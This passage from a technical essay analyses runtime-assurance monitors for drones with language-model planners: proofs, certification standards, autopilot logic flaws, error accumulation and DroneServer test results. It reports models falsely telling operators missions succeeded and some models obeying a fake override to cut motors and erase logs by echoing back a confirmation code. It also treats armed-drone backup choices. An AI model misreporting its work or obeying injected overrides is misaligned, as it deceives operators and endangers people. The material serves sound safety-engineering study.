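Every guarantee described so far depends on parts of the system other than the planner. The drone heading for a fence at 15 metres per second stops in time only if the monitor acts at the 37.1-metre mark, the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the measured position is within 3 metres of the truth. Before the flight, engineers have to show that:

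- the monitor gives the right answer for every state and command it could receive, and gives it before the deadline;
- the backup controller keeps the vehicle safe from every state in which it might take over;
- the sensors are accurate and frequent enough for the monitor to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

The autopilot is part of all this too, because it carries out the backup's commands as well as the planner's.

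A standard for drones with runtime assurance combines the first two requirements in a formula. In ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, the system's coverage is

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

D_RF contains the operating points where at least one backup can keep the vehicle safe, and D_M contains those where at least one monitor can detect trouble. Engineers need evidence for both sets at design time. If they have analysed the monitor up to 20 metres per second but the backup only up to 12, the vehicle may fly no faster than 12 under the planner's control.

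### Right answers that arrive too late

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, separates the proof that a command is right from the proof that it arrives on time. The first proof relies on a small component that, much like a simplex monitor, replaces any command that would leave the drone unable to stay inside the fence. Engineers can verify this component exhaustively because it is small and they know exactly what it should do.

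Timing is harder to guarantee when the monitor shares a computer with other software. Suppose each task i needs at most Cᵢ of processor time in every period Tᵢ, and tasks with shorter periods have priority. A classic result by Liu and Layland guarantees that every task finishes on time if

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 0.69.

If attitude control takes 1 millisecond in every 2.5 and the monitor takes 2 in every 10, the sum is 0.6 and both always meet their deadlines. Adding an image-processing task that takes 15 milliseconds in every 50 raises the sum to 0.9, and this rule then no longer guarantees that all three tasks meet their deadlines, although they still might.

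The rule also fails if a task runs longer than its stated maximum, for example because the program is stuck in a loop. De Niza and colleagues therefore have the operating system pause any task that uses up its time budget. Just before the deadline, a short piece of verified code sends a default command, which for their drone was to hover. These measures address the kind of fault that caused the crashes in Desai and colleagues' simulations, where the monitor triggered the switch but the backup ran late.

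In de Niza and colleagues' experiment with a small Parrot drone, the safety check was sometimes late. The check used the solver Z3, as SafePilot does, and the researchers could not guarantee a maximum running time for it. When Z3 took too long, the timer triggered the hover command and the drone stayed inside the fence. A monitor that calls a general-purpose solver needs such a timer, and also a rule for handling late answers, which are based on old sensor readings.

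The drone flew in a laboratory where six motion-capture cameras measured its position. Outdoor drones do not have this external tracking, so the experiment did not test the sensors in realistic conditions.

### What NASA proved once and what each user must add

*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, gives a general safety proof for simplex designs. The proof is written in PVS, a program that checks every step, and covers the vehicle's continuous motion as well as the software's decisions.

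Let S be the safety property, such as "short of the fence". Let M be the condition under which the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge, and let τ be the longest time between checks. G is a condition that the user chooses to describe the states in which the backup can safely take over. NASA's rule states that S always holds if the user proves three things:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
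2. From any safe state, the unverified controller keeps S true while the monitor checks M at least every τ, and if M has become false, G is true.
3. From any state where G is true, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

NASA has already proved that the conclusion follows from these three statements, but each user still has to supply S, M, G, τ, the equations of motion and the backup, and prove the three statements for their own vehicle. The unverified controller can remain a black box, but the user has to put some limit on what it can do, such as a maximum acceleration.

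Slagel and colleagues illustrate the rule with a vehicle that starts from rest and has to stop before a line. Suppose the line is 100 metres away and the vehicle can speed up or brake at 4 metres per second squared. By the halfway point, it can reach at most 20 metres per second, and braking from that speed takes the remaining 50 metres. G can therefore be "no more than halfway, and no faster than 20 metres per second".

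The vehicle might pass the halfway point while the monitor is not checking, and it can get there as little as 5 seconds after the start. The time between checks, τ, therefore can't exceed 5 seconds. If the monitor checks every half second, the backup has to take over whenever a check shows the vehicle beyond 40.5 metres, because a vehicle at that point could be halfway by the next check. The NASA team discovered the need for a limit on τ while trying to complete the proof.

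In 2024, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, applied the framework to three drone operations: following another drone, avoiding an oncoming one, and turning back before leaving a permitted area. In the second operation, the backup moves the drone sideways until the two can pass at a safe distance D. With a maximum sideways acceleration of A and a maximum speed of V for each drone, it has to start while they are at least

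D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

apart. If D is 50 metres, A is 4 metres per second squared, V is 15 metres per second and the monitor checks every half second, that distance is 215 metres. If the other aircraft is a light aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second, the same reasoning gives about 408 metres. A proof that assumed 15 would not apply to that encounter, and it would not apply either if the other aircraft swerved.

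Users should work from the computer-checked files, because the formula printed in the paper for following another drone is wrong. Suppose the follower can fly 10 metres per second faster than the leader and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, with checks every half second. The gap can shrink by 5 metres before the monitor's next check and by another 12.5 during braking, so the follower needs 17.5 metres on top of the minimum separation. The printed formula gives 12 metres. It also gives a smaller distance when the checks are further apart, when it should give a larger one. The mistake is probably in the write-up, but an engineer who copied the formula into a monitor could let the follower come 5.5 metres closer than the minimum separation.

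The 2024 paper also covers handing control back. It gives one rule for proving that the system stays safe when control can pass in both directions, and another for proving that the backup has some way of restoring condition M, so that the unverified controller can resume. The second rule doesn't guarantee that every recovery will restore M, so a drone could stay safe under its backup without ever finishing the mission.

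For a drone with a language-model planner, the autopilot usually sets the limits on speed and acceleration, so the second of the three proofs depends on the autopilot enforcing them. Slagel and colleagues do not address the practical difficulties of deployment.

### What "certified" means for flight software

An aviation authority certifies an aircraft when it accepts evidence that the aircraft meets the airworthiness rules. For software, that evidence usually follows DO-178C, which sets objectives for how developers plan, write and verify the code. Developers have to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, but no line in a language model corresponds to a requirement such as "photograph the north pier". *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) identifies this tracing as the point where the process fails for neural networks.

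DO-178C dates from 2011 and is still the current version, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The FAA accepts it as one way to comply with the rules but does not require it, under the policy in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which remains active. A status list from the FAA (2025) mentions a possible revision that is connected with a new document on off-the-shelf and open-source software and could matter a great deal to drone makers.

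F3269 offers an alternative for functions that can't go through this process. It makes the operation safe by putting certified components around the complex function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn in *ASTM F3269* that people can easily mistake this for a way to certify the function itself. The surrounding components need the same level of assurance that the function would have needed, so if a planner's mistake could cause a catastrophe, the monitor and backup have to meet Level A, the most demanding level. Developers save work because they have much less code to certify and can update the planner with little change to the approval.

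A drone developer could test several of the standard's requirements directly. The designer must measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and make sure that exactly one controller is in command at any moment. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, and tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so a drone that meets the standard still needs other evidence.

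In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how a neural-network controller behind a barrier filter could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness handbook. The handbook's usual reasoning is that a verified controller in a verified vehicle produces safe behaviour. They replaced this with a longer argument that relies on a verified filter and simpler facts about the controller and the vehicle.

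They studied the chapters on system safety and software and found two criteria that a neural controller could not practically meet in the usual way. Their argument satisfies the one that requires a plan for verifying every function. It only partly satisfies the other, which requires evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, because the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. It would not cover an attack on the wrong vehicle unless someone could express that hazard as a constraint.

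The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulation results and expert reviews. Some of that evidence must show that the filter can satisfy all its constraints at once. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important chapters of the handbook, such as those on systems engineering and flight technology. Their study also leaves out the chapter on armaments.

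The 2023 argument uses an edition of the handbook that is no longer current. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026) reports that a new edition appeared on 29 May 2026. The new edition drops the old criterion statements and separates the evidence needed before flight testing from the evidence needed later. Anyone using the 2023 argument will have to match it to the new text. A language-model planner would also need a new argument, because the original concerns a controller that sends continuous control inputs.

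PX4 and ArduPilot, the common open-source drone autopilots, are not certified. NASA also assumes that a small drone's autopilot is uncertified. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which the runtime assurance software ran independently of the "unassured autopilot". Many small drones lack that independence because their monitor sends "hold" or "return home" to the same autopilot that flies the mission, which makes the autopilot part of the backup.

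### How a drone can fly through a correct monitor's limits

*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. These flaws make the autopilot do the wrong thing without crashing, so ordinary bug-finding tools tend to miss them.

Liang and colleagues used three language-model agents to find flaws in the autopilot's code. A conventional program first traced how each MAVLink command affects the rest of the code. The first agent read these traces and suggested possible flaws, the second wrote tests and ran them in a simulator, and the third searched the flight logs for the predicted behaviour. The tracing was important because, in a small preliminary trial, GPT-5.4 found a known flaw every time when given only the relevant code, but never when given the complete source files.

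The first agent suggested 428 flaws. The system set aside 235 that it could not test without particular hardware, such as a camera mount, and tested the other 193. The third agent rejected 46 of those. Two human experts checked the remaining 147 and rejected 40. Removing two duplicates left 105 flaws. Of these, 57 involve the handling of command inputs, 29 involve parts of the autopilot that disagree about the current state, 11 break the MAVLink specification and 8 are failures to apply a safeguard.

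There are probably more flaws than those confirmed. In a separate test on 50 flight logs, the third agent missed 6 of 25 confirmed flaws, and nobody tested the 235 suggestions that needed hardware. The confirmed cases come from simulation, and the count does not show how often any of these flaws would occur on a normal flight. But four of the flaws in PX4 could take a drone outside its envelope or trap it at the edge, even if the monitor makes every decision correctly.

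PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly zones when the operator uploads it, but does not reliably recheck it when the operator adds a zone. Suppose a helicopter lands beside the bridge and the operator draws a no-fly zone around the helicopter. PX4 may accept the zone and still fly the old route through it. An independent monitor should recheck the rest of the route whenever a limit changes, and should stop the drone before rechecking if the next waypoint is close.

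Another flaw in PX4 makes a pause fail because one part of the software records that the drone is holding its position while another part keeps the next waypoint as its target. The display changes to "hold", but the drone flies on. This could prevent any backup that stops the drone by ordering a pause from working, so the monitor should check that the drone is slowing down. The fence drone would travel another 15 metres during a one-second check, so the backup would have to act 52.1 metres from the fence to leave room for a second attempt. That attempt should use a different route through the software, or it may fail for the same reason.

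The return-home function can fly a drone into a no-fly zone. PX4 lets the operator move the home point during a flight but doesn't consistently check the new position. If that position is in a no-fly zone, the error stays hidden until the battery runs low or the radio link drops and the drone flies there. DroneServer sends a drone home when it breaches the fence, so it would be relying on this function just when the drone most needs a safe destination. The monitor should treat every change of home as a new destination and check both the position and the route to it.

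The last of the four affects a drone in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. If wind pushes it into the zone ahead, PX4 backs it out, which can carry it into the zone behind, and PX4 then sends it forward again. With the fence drone's brakes, delay and position error, a drone backing out at 5 metres per second needs about 8 metres to stop, so a narrower corridor may trap it even though each recovery is sensible by itself. Trying to prove NASA's third statement for this backup would expose the problem, because the proof would fail. Rowanhill and colleagues require constraints that the filter can satisfy together, to catch the same problem.

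ArduPilot has a more worrying flaw for drones that drop payloads. A mission can include a command to fly to a location and place a payload there. If the command's latitude and longitude are both zero, ArduPilot accepts them as a real location during the upload but later treats them as missing, and starts placing the payload wherever the drone is. A planner that fills in missing coordinates with zeros could trigger this. A monitor with its own geofence would easily catch the error, because zero latitude and longitude is a point in the Atlantic off West Africa.

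Liang and colleagues did not look for flaws in sensor drivers or low-level controllers, or test the effects of false satellite signals.

### One bad signal for the planner and the monitor

A monitor that takes its position from the same receiver as the planner can't catch the planner's navigation errors when that receiver is wrong. Suppose the planner and the monitor each have a badly wrong position on one flight in 1,000. If these faults are independent, they occur together on one flight in a million. If the planner and monitor share a receiver that fails on one flight in 2,000, both positions are wrong together at least 500 times as often.

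F3269 addresses this with an "input manager", a trusted component that checks data before the monitor uses it. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and checks whether independent measurements agree. ASTM also allows several monitors that use different methods and inputs. On a drone, for example, one monitor could use satellite positioning while another uses a camera that tracks the ground.

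Jamming is usually the easier fault to detect, because the receiver loses the signal. The drone can then estimate its position from its accelerometers, but the error grows quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The fence drone's 3-metre allowance would be too small after 11 seconds. To stay valid, the monitor has to keep widening its margins while the signal is missing, and eventually they will leave the drone nowhere to fly.

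Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, is harder to detect. If the false position drifts by half a metre every second, the drone is 30 metres off after a minute. A single comparison with a camera that measures speed to within 1 metre per second would not reveal the drift, but comparing the distance travelled over a longer period or recognizing a landmark might. Even accurate sensors may be unable to distinguish two situations that call for different actions.

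A bad signal can also affect the backup. Braking to a hover requires data on the drone's motion, and flying home requires its position. ASTM recommends that a backup notify the monitor when it can't work, and requires the monitor to have an order of priority when several backups are available. If a drone may lose satellite positioning, at least one of its backups should work without it.

### A safe backup for an armed drone

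The F-16's backup maneuver is simple to choose because rolling upright and pulling up is almost always right for an aircraft about to hit the ground. A camera drone over an empty field can hover and then land. If a drone is over a battlefield or carries a weapon, each of the usual backup maneuvers can hurt someone.

| Backup action | What it needs | Hazard in a contested area | Added hazard with a live weapon |
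|---|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | Battery charge and a way to hold position | Easy to shoot down; may drift if jammed | The weapon stays overhead until the charge runs out |
| Land on the spot | Height above the ground | The enemy may capture the drone and its data | People nearby may find the weapon |
| Return home | Position, charge and a clear route | May lead the enemy to the operators | Brings the weapon back over friendly forces |
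| Fly to a chosen recovery area | Position, charge and an up-to-date map | The enemy may have reached the area first | People may have moved into the area |
| Self-destruct in the air | A reliable trigger | Debris falls on whoever is below | The explosion may injure people below |

A formal proof won't settle the choice of backup. NASA's third statement requires the backup to preserve the safety property S, and if S covers only collisions and boundaries, a backup that lands a drone carrying a live weapon in a playground satisfies it. A designer could add "never land with a live weapon outside the recovery area" to S. But then the drone must always keep enough charge to reach that area, so its envelope becomes a circle that shrinks throughout the flight. If it uses 1% of its charge every 100 metres and has 20% left, it can be no more than 2 kilometres away, even before any allowance for wind.

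It helps to treat the weapon separately from the vehicle. When the monitor takes over, it should first block the weapon's release and, if possible, return the weapon to a safe state. Neither step needs a known position or a radio link, and both make the remaining choices less dangerous. It may be impossible to make some weapons safe again once they are armed, so arming them deserves a stricter check than almost any movement command.

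An enemy can also learn what the backup does. If every drone lands when it loses its satellite signal, an enemy can collect drones by jamming them. If every drone flies home, the enemy can follow one. Self-destruction, which Nordic Wing chose for its Raptors, prevents capture but lets an enemy destroy drones just by jamming them for long enough. Varying the response would make it less predictable, but engineers would have to verify each variation as a separate backup.

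The commander responsible for the mission should rank these actions before take-off, because the ranking involves trade-offs between risks to civilians, friendly forces and equipment. The ranking will also differ from place to place. For example, landing may be the best choice in open country but the worst in a village. If the monitor has a reliable position, it can look up the right action on a map. Otherwise, it needs a single default that is tolerable anywhere the drone might be. For a multirotor that can make its weapon safe, that default is probably to do so and then land. If the weapon can't be made safe and there may be civilians below, none of the actions in the table is an acceptable default, and the drone should not be flying there under an unverified planner.

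## Working out how far the envelope contains accumulating planner errors

Suppose a planner makes 50 decisions during a mission, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. It would get all 50 right in 36% of missions (0.98⁵⁰) and make at least one error in the other 64%.

A monitor might catch every error it tests for but test for only half of the planner's errors. It would refuse a waypoint beyond the fence, for example, but accept one at the wrong pier. The planner would still make an untested error on 1% of its decisions, so 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of 50-decision missions would contain at least one, and the share would be higher for longer missions.

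| Share of errors the monitor tests for | 50-decision missions with an untested error | 200-decision missions with an untested error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 98% |
| 50% | 39% | 87% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

The fence check in this example is already perfect, so these figures can improve only if the monitor tests for more kinds of error, or the planner makes fewer errors or fewer decisions.

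An untested error need not ruin the mission, since the planner may notice and correct it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents, mostly on research questions, and found little such correction. The original error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed was 67% of the run. On a 50-decision mission, that would mean an error at about the ninth decision that stays hidden for another 33. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so its figures don't show how often agents correct themselves and succeed.

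### When errors depend on one another

If errors tend to occur together, fewer missions contain one, but the affected missions contain more. Suppose the planner makes no errors on four missions out of five and gets 10% of its decisions wrong on the fifth, perhaps because the map is poor. Its average error rate is still 2%, but about 80% of missions are error-free, and the bad ones contain five errors on average. If the monitor tests for half of the errors, 18% of missions contain one that it doesn't test for, compared with 39% when errors are independent. Dependence can also spread errors more evenly across missions. If every mission contained exactly one error, the average rate would again be 2%, but no mission would be error-free.

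Errors can cluster because one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models keeping track of a changing state made an error on 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after an error. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which errors in a model's history caused further errors regardless of the model's size, but not when the model reasoned before answering. With rates of 3.1% and 8.9%, clustering makes little difference to the share of error-free missions. About 21% of 50-step missions would be error-free, compared with 19% if the same average number of errors occurred independently.

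Differences between tasks seem to matter more. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar pattern within puzzles, where models made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers didn't help, because the model kept making the same mistake. The hard steps often differed between models, so adding a second model might still help. An operator who flies the same easy survey 100 times therefore learns little about the error rate on a harder one.

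It is also unclear whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a constant risk as a baseline, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as the task proceeds. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Even if the risk were constant within every task, the hard tasks would tend to fail early and leave the easy ones, so the average risk would appear to fall. Assuming independent errors is therefore a reasonable start, but operators need to measure failures on missions of the length they intend to fly.

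### A bound that holds for any planner

The errors that the monitor does test for can accumulate in the planner without requiring a larger allowance at the fence. Suppose a planner tracks its position by adding up its own moves, and each move is off by a metre in the same direction. After 50 moves, the planner's estimate is wrong by 50 metres. The monitor measures the drone's position again before every move, so it needs the same 3-metre allowance on the fiftieth move as on the first. The drone stays inside the fence, although it may be at the wrong pier.

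Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the chance that the vehicle breaks a safety rule at any time during the mission is at most

Γ + Σε + η

whatever the planner does. The result holds even if somebody replaces the planner in mid-flight, or if the planner knows the vehicle's true state and is looking for a command that will cause a violation. The three terms measure failures in the rest of the system:

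- **Γ** is the chance that the monitor is ever wrong about where the vehicle might be. At each decision, the monitor works out a region of possible states from its measurements, such as "within 3 metres of the measured position". Γ is the chance that the true state falls outside this region at any point in the mission.
- **ε** is the chance, at one decision, that the monitor permits a command that would be unsafe from some state in the region. Σε is the sum of these chances over all the decisions.
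- **η** is the chance that the safety case made at design time fails, for example because the backup cannot do what its proof assumed.

If the true state is in the region and every permitted command is safe from every state in the region, then every permitted command is safe. The planner can only choose one of those commands or propose something else, which triggers the backup. A violation therefore requires at least one of the three kinds of failure, so its probability can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures depend on one another.

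The main conditions are that the no-bypass rule holds and that nothing the planner writes can add an unsafe command to the permitted set. A monitor that skipped a check whenever the planner reported high confidence would let the planner add such a command. The values of Γ, ε and η must also hold for every planner.

To apply the bound to the fence drone, suppose the true position leaves the 3-metre region on at most one mission in 1,000, so Γ is 0.001. Let ε be 0.00001 at each of 50 decisions, which adds 0.0005, and let η be another 0.0005. The chance of a violation is then at most 0.002, or one mission in 500. This bound holds whether the planner gets 2% or 60% of its decisions wrong.

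The monitor's own errors can also accumulate, however. If it checks ten times a second for half an hour, it makes 18,000 checks, and Σε rises from 0.0005 to 0.18. This raises the bound to about 0.18, which is too high to be useful. Wan and colleagues recommend a deterministic monitor that engineers have shown to permit only commands that are safe throughout the region. Then ε is zero, and the bound is 0.0015 however often the monitor runs.

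Γ is the hardest of the three to establish. Engineers might measure position and velocity in three dimensions and give each of the six numbers a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six ranges are right is only 74% at any one moment, and lower over a whole flight. The planner also chooses where the drone goes, so a value of Γ measured over open water may be far too low once the planner sends the drone under the bridge deck, where satellite signals are poor.

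Ramos Silva and Burke found a failure of this kind on a real drone. Nearby electronics had warmed the barometer that the autopilot used to measure height. After take-off, air from the propellers cooled the barometer, which then registered a false climb of 0.5 to 0.9 metres per degree of cooling. The autopilot descended to compensate, while every altitude display stayed steady. Four degrees of cooling would make the drone sink by 2 to 3.6 metres. Neither the safety checks nor the language model detected the fault.

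The bound covers only violations of rules that engineers have written in terms of the vehicle's state, and it gives no assurance about the pier. Wan and colleagues' result is also purely mathematical, and they report no vehicle tests.

### Ten tries at a 95% test

Some monitors judge each proposal separately, for example by running a simulation with random gusts or using a learned model to estimate how dangerous the command is. Suppose such a test rejects an unsafe command 95% of the time. If the planner proposes another unsafe command after each rejection, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After 50 tries, it is about 92%.

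Wan and colleagues stress that this requires no bad intent, because retrying after a refusal is a normal way to run a language model. PEACE and DroneServer both invite retries, but they check positions against a fixed fence rather than using a random test.

The 40% figure assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. If the test either lets all ten commands through or stops all ten, the chance stays at 5%. If its mistakes never coincide, the chance rises to 50%. Running the test again on the same command does not reliably fix this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyses imperfect checkers of AI output, points out that repeated checks of one candidate are not independent.

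A command that passes after a string of refusals also deserves more suspicion than one that passes straight away. Suppose the test accepts every safe command and 5% of unsafe ones. If 90% of a planner's proposals are safe, about 0.6% of the accepted commands are unsafe. If the planner is performing badly and only 10% of its proposals are safe, the figure is 31%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this effect in mathematics problems, where accepted answers were more often wrong when the model had needed more attempts.

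As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose certifying the whole permitted set. The monitor works out every command it would allow before it considers any proposal, and engineers limit the chance that this set contains even one unsafe command. If that chance is 5%, it stays at 5% whether the planner tries once or 10,000 times, because the monitor compares every proposal with the same set. Wan and colleagues prove that, at a single decision, the highest chance any planner can have of getting an unsafe command past the monitor equals the chance that the set contains one. A designer who wants to protect against every possible planner therefore has to control that chance.

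A fence monitor can permit only commands that would keep the drone inside the fence from every position within 3 metres of the measured one. If the planner submits ten waypoints beyond the fence, the monitor refuses all ten. It also refuses some commands that would have been safe from the drone's actual position. A more accurate sensor shrinks the region of possible positions, so the monitor can permit more commands, but a second theorem in the paper establishes a limit on what any monitor can do when its sensors cannot distinguish two situations.

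### What happened on DroneServer's flights

In tests of DroneServer's fence, a simulated drone never left its permitted zone. Ramos Silva and Burke ordered language models to fly it to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the zone. They tested eleven model configurations five times on each of two autopilots, for 110 trials in all. The model declined the order in 48 trials, and in the other 62 it sent the command and the server blocked it.

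Only the 62 blocked commands tested the fence. Even if they had been independent trials, 62 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%. But they all repeated one very easy check, so they are good evidence that the server refuses a flagrant violation and weak evidence about how it handles a waypoint two metres outside the fence. Ramos Silva and Burke also tested a closer target, 30 metres outside the fence, on a real drone in a netted cage. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and landed normally.

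A vehicle could stay inside the fence and still fail its mission. Of 1,037 scored trials, all but 27 simulated, 123 failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported success to the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke could detect these false reports because they judged each trial from flight data rather than from the model's report. In one case, the vehicle should have been at the launch point, but the message reporting the mission complete gave its position as 1,209 metres away.

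The server had written 30 of the 62 false success messages, and the models repeated them. In 16 of the failed trials, the software that runs uploaded missions left parts of the route unflown, and in 10 of these the model passed on the server's report that the mission was complete. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed the software and flew the affected missions again, but some still failed, with the drone taking off but never leaving the launch point.

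The largest group of failures, 20 trials, came from a tool that reported "success" when the autopilot accepted a movement command, not when the drone arrived. The models sent the next command too early and reported all 20 missions as successes. They were partly at fault, because the tool's description included an instruction to check for arrival. In contrast, the models made no false claims in the 18 failures where they could plainly see the error. A monitor that checks only whether the next command is safe can't correct a false report, so the operator needs a report based on measured positions.

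In another 13 failures, models defeated a weaker check by persisting. The models received a fake system override telling them to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The height limit stopped every attempt to climb. The server required a confirmation code to cut the motors, but it sent the code to the model that had requested the cut, and some models sent it back. Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten trials with its reasoning turned off and refused every time with reasoning on, although this difference comes from a single model.

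The long missions come closest to testing accumulated error. The models had to run a simulated 16-waypoint survey lasting more than ten minutes and monitor it to the end. Three of nine scored trials passed, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 65%. On the shorter missions, excluding safety tests, eight of the eleven configurations passed at least 90% of their trials on the same autopilot.

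Ramos Silva and Burke also flew a longer simulated survey, which a fixed script started and the server tracked. The drone flew for 37.8 minutes and completed all 19 items in its plan, although the script was disconnected for four of those minutes. No language model took part, so the flight doesn't show how much the server would improve a planner. Still, it points to an effective way to limit accumulated error. A planner that gets 2% of its decisions wrong has a 98% chance of getting one decision right but only a 36% chance of getting 50 right in a row. If the planner can upload a whole survey in one decision and leave the waypoints to the autopilot, it has far fewer chances to go wrong. The uploaded plan then needs a thorough check, because a mistake in it affects the whole flight.

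### Catching mission errors before they become irreversible

A mission-level monitor can test for some of the errors that a platform-level monitor misses. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri measured how much this helps. They altered a planner's commands in a highway simulator so that the car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted region or use too much of its budget to finish. These commands could still be safe to drive. They tested each monitor on 108 such missions, and the success rates are accurate to within about nine percentage points.

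| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Backup actions per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, platform safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Collision avoidance | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Platform safety, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and platform safety, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

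The platform-level monitors detected none of the mission faults. The monitor that applied mission rules only to the current state often detected faults too late to save the mission. Detecting them in time required predicting what the command would lead to. When the full monitor looked one step ahead, the car completed 52% of its missions and needed about 17 backup actions per mission. When it looked four steps ahead, the car completed 72% and needed about five.

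The planner in these tests followed fixed rules. Tsai and Hariri also ran a small pilot with a learned driving controller, using 36 missions per method. The controller completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a platform-level monitor and 75% with the mission-level one. Neither planner was a language model, and a language model might make other kinds of mistakes. The injected faults also matched the rules the monitor checked. If someone had entered the wrong checkpoint in the mission, the monitor would have helped the car reach it.

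Tsai and Hariri examined 30 missions that still failed under the full monitor. The backup intervened in all 30, but it could only keep to its lane and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. The car failed on platform safety in 24 missions and entered a restricted region in the other six. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine of the failures. In Wan and colleagues' terms, η was large because the backup could not do what a safety case would have required. A better backup, or a planner able to find a new route, would have helped more than a better detector.

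Some mission rules apply to a group of drones rather than to any one of them. Suppose three drones must watch a bridge. Each can safely go home to recharge, but if all three leave together, the bridge is left unwatched. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a monitor for such shared tasks in surveillance swarms, which its designers tested in simulation. If the radio link is too poor to tell whether the swarm is covering its task, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of assuming that it is. This is a sensible rule for any mission-level check that depends on a radio link.

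### What becomes of a contained error

After the monitor stops a bad command, the planner may fail to find a good one. In DroneServer's ordinary simulated missions, when the server had rejected a command or a command had failed, the models completed 46 of 67 trials on ArduPilot and 39 of 74 on PX4. On ArduPilot, four models recovered every time, while Grok 4.20 never did, with or without reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite a similar effect in a coding agent. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit.

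False rejections are another drawback, and they accumulate in the same way as planner errors. When Tsai and Hariri ran missions without injected faults, their monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands with a four-step lookahead and 2% with an eight-step lookahead. The success rates for these runs are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six runs at each setting, and the difference could easily be due to chance. At the 8% rate, a mission with 50 acceptable commands would have four false rejections on average, and fewer than 2% of such missions would have none.

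Rejections use up time and charge. Suppose each one takes 30 seconds, while the drone brakes, hovers, waits for a new command and gets moving again. Four false rejections and an average of 0.5 correct ones would then take two and a quarter minutes, or 11% of the battery of a drone that can fly for 20 minutes. The energy check will still bring the drone home safely, but possibly before it has reached the last few waypoints.

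Planners can also waste charge without breaking any rule. In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hover for about ten seconds. The models had no clock. Their hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 were within two seconds of the request. If a survey had 16 such pauses and each lasted 26.7 seconds, the drone would spend about four and a half extra minutes hovering.

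In the worst case, containment traps the drone. One model in the DroneServer tests flew a simulated drone to a hospital and then set a geofence around the destination. The server enforced the new fence by refusing every command that would have brought the drone home, and the model reported that it had abandoned the mission. Exempting the flight home from limits that the planner adds would have prevented this.

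A planner can keep proposing waypoints beyond the fence until the battery runs low and the backup takes the drone home. The fence will have contained every error, but the operator will have no photographs. Ending the attempt after a set number of consecutive refusals, perhaps three, would leave enough charge for the operator to correct the instructions and try again.

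## Finding orders that pass every check and are still wrong

Just as the highway monitors for platform safety missed every mission fault, the checks on an armed drone can pass an order to attack the wrong people. The false success reports on DroneServer suggest that the operator may not hear about the mistake.

### A second truck under canvas

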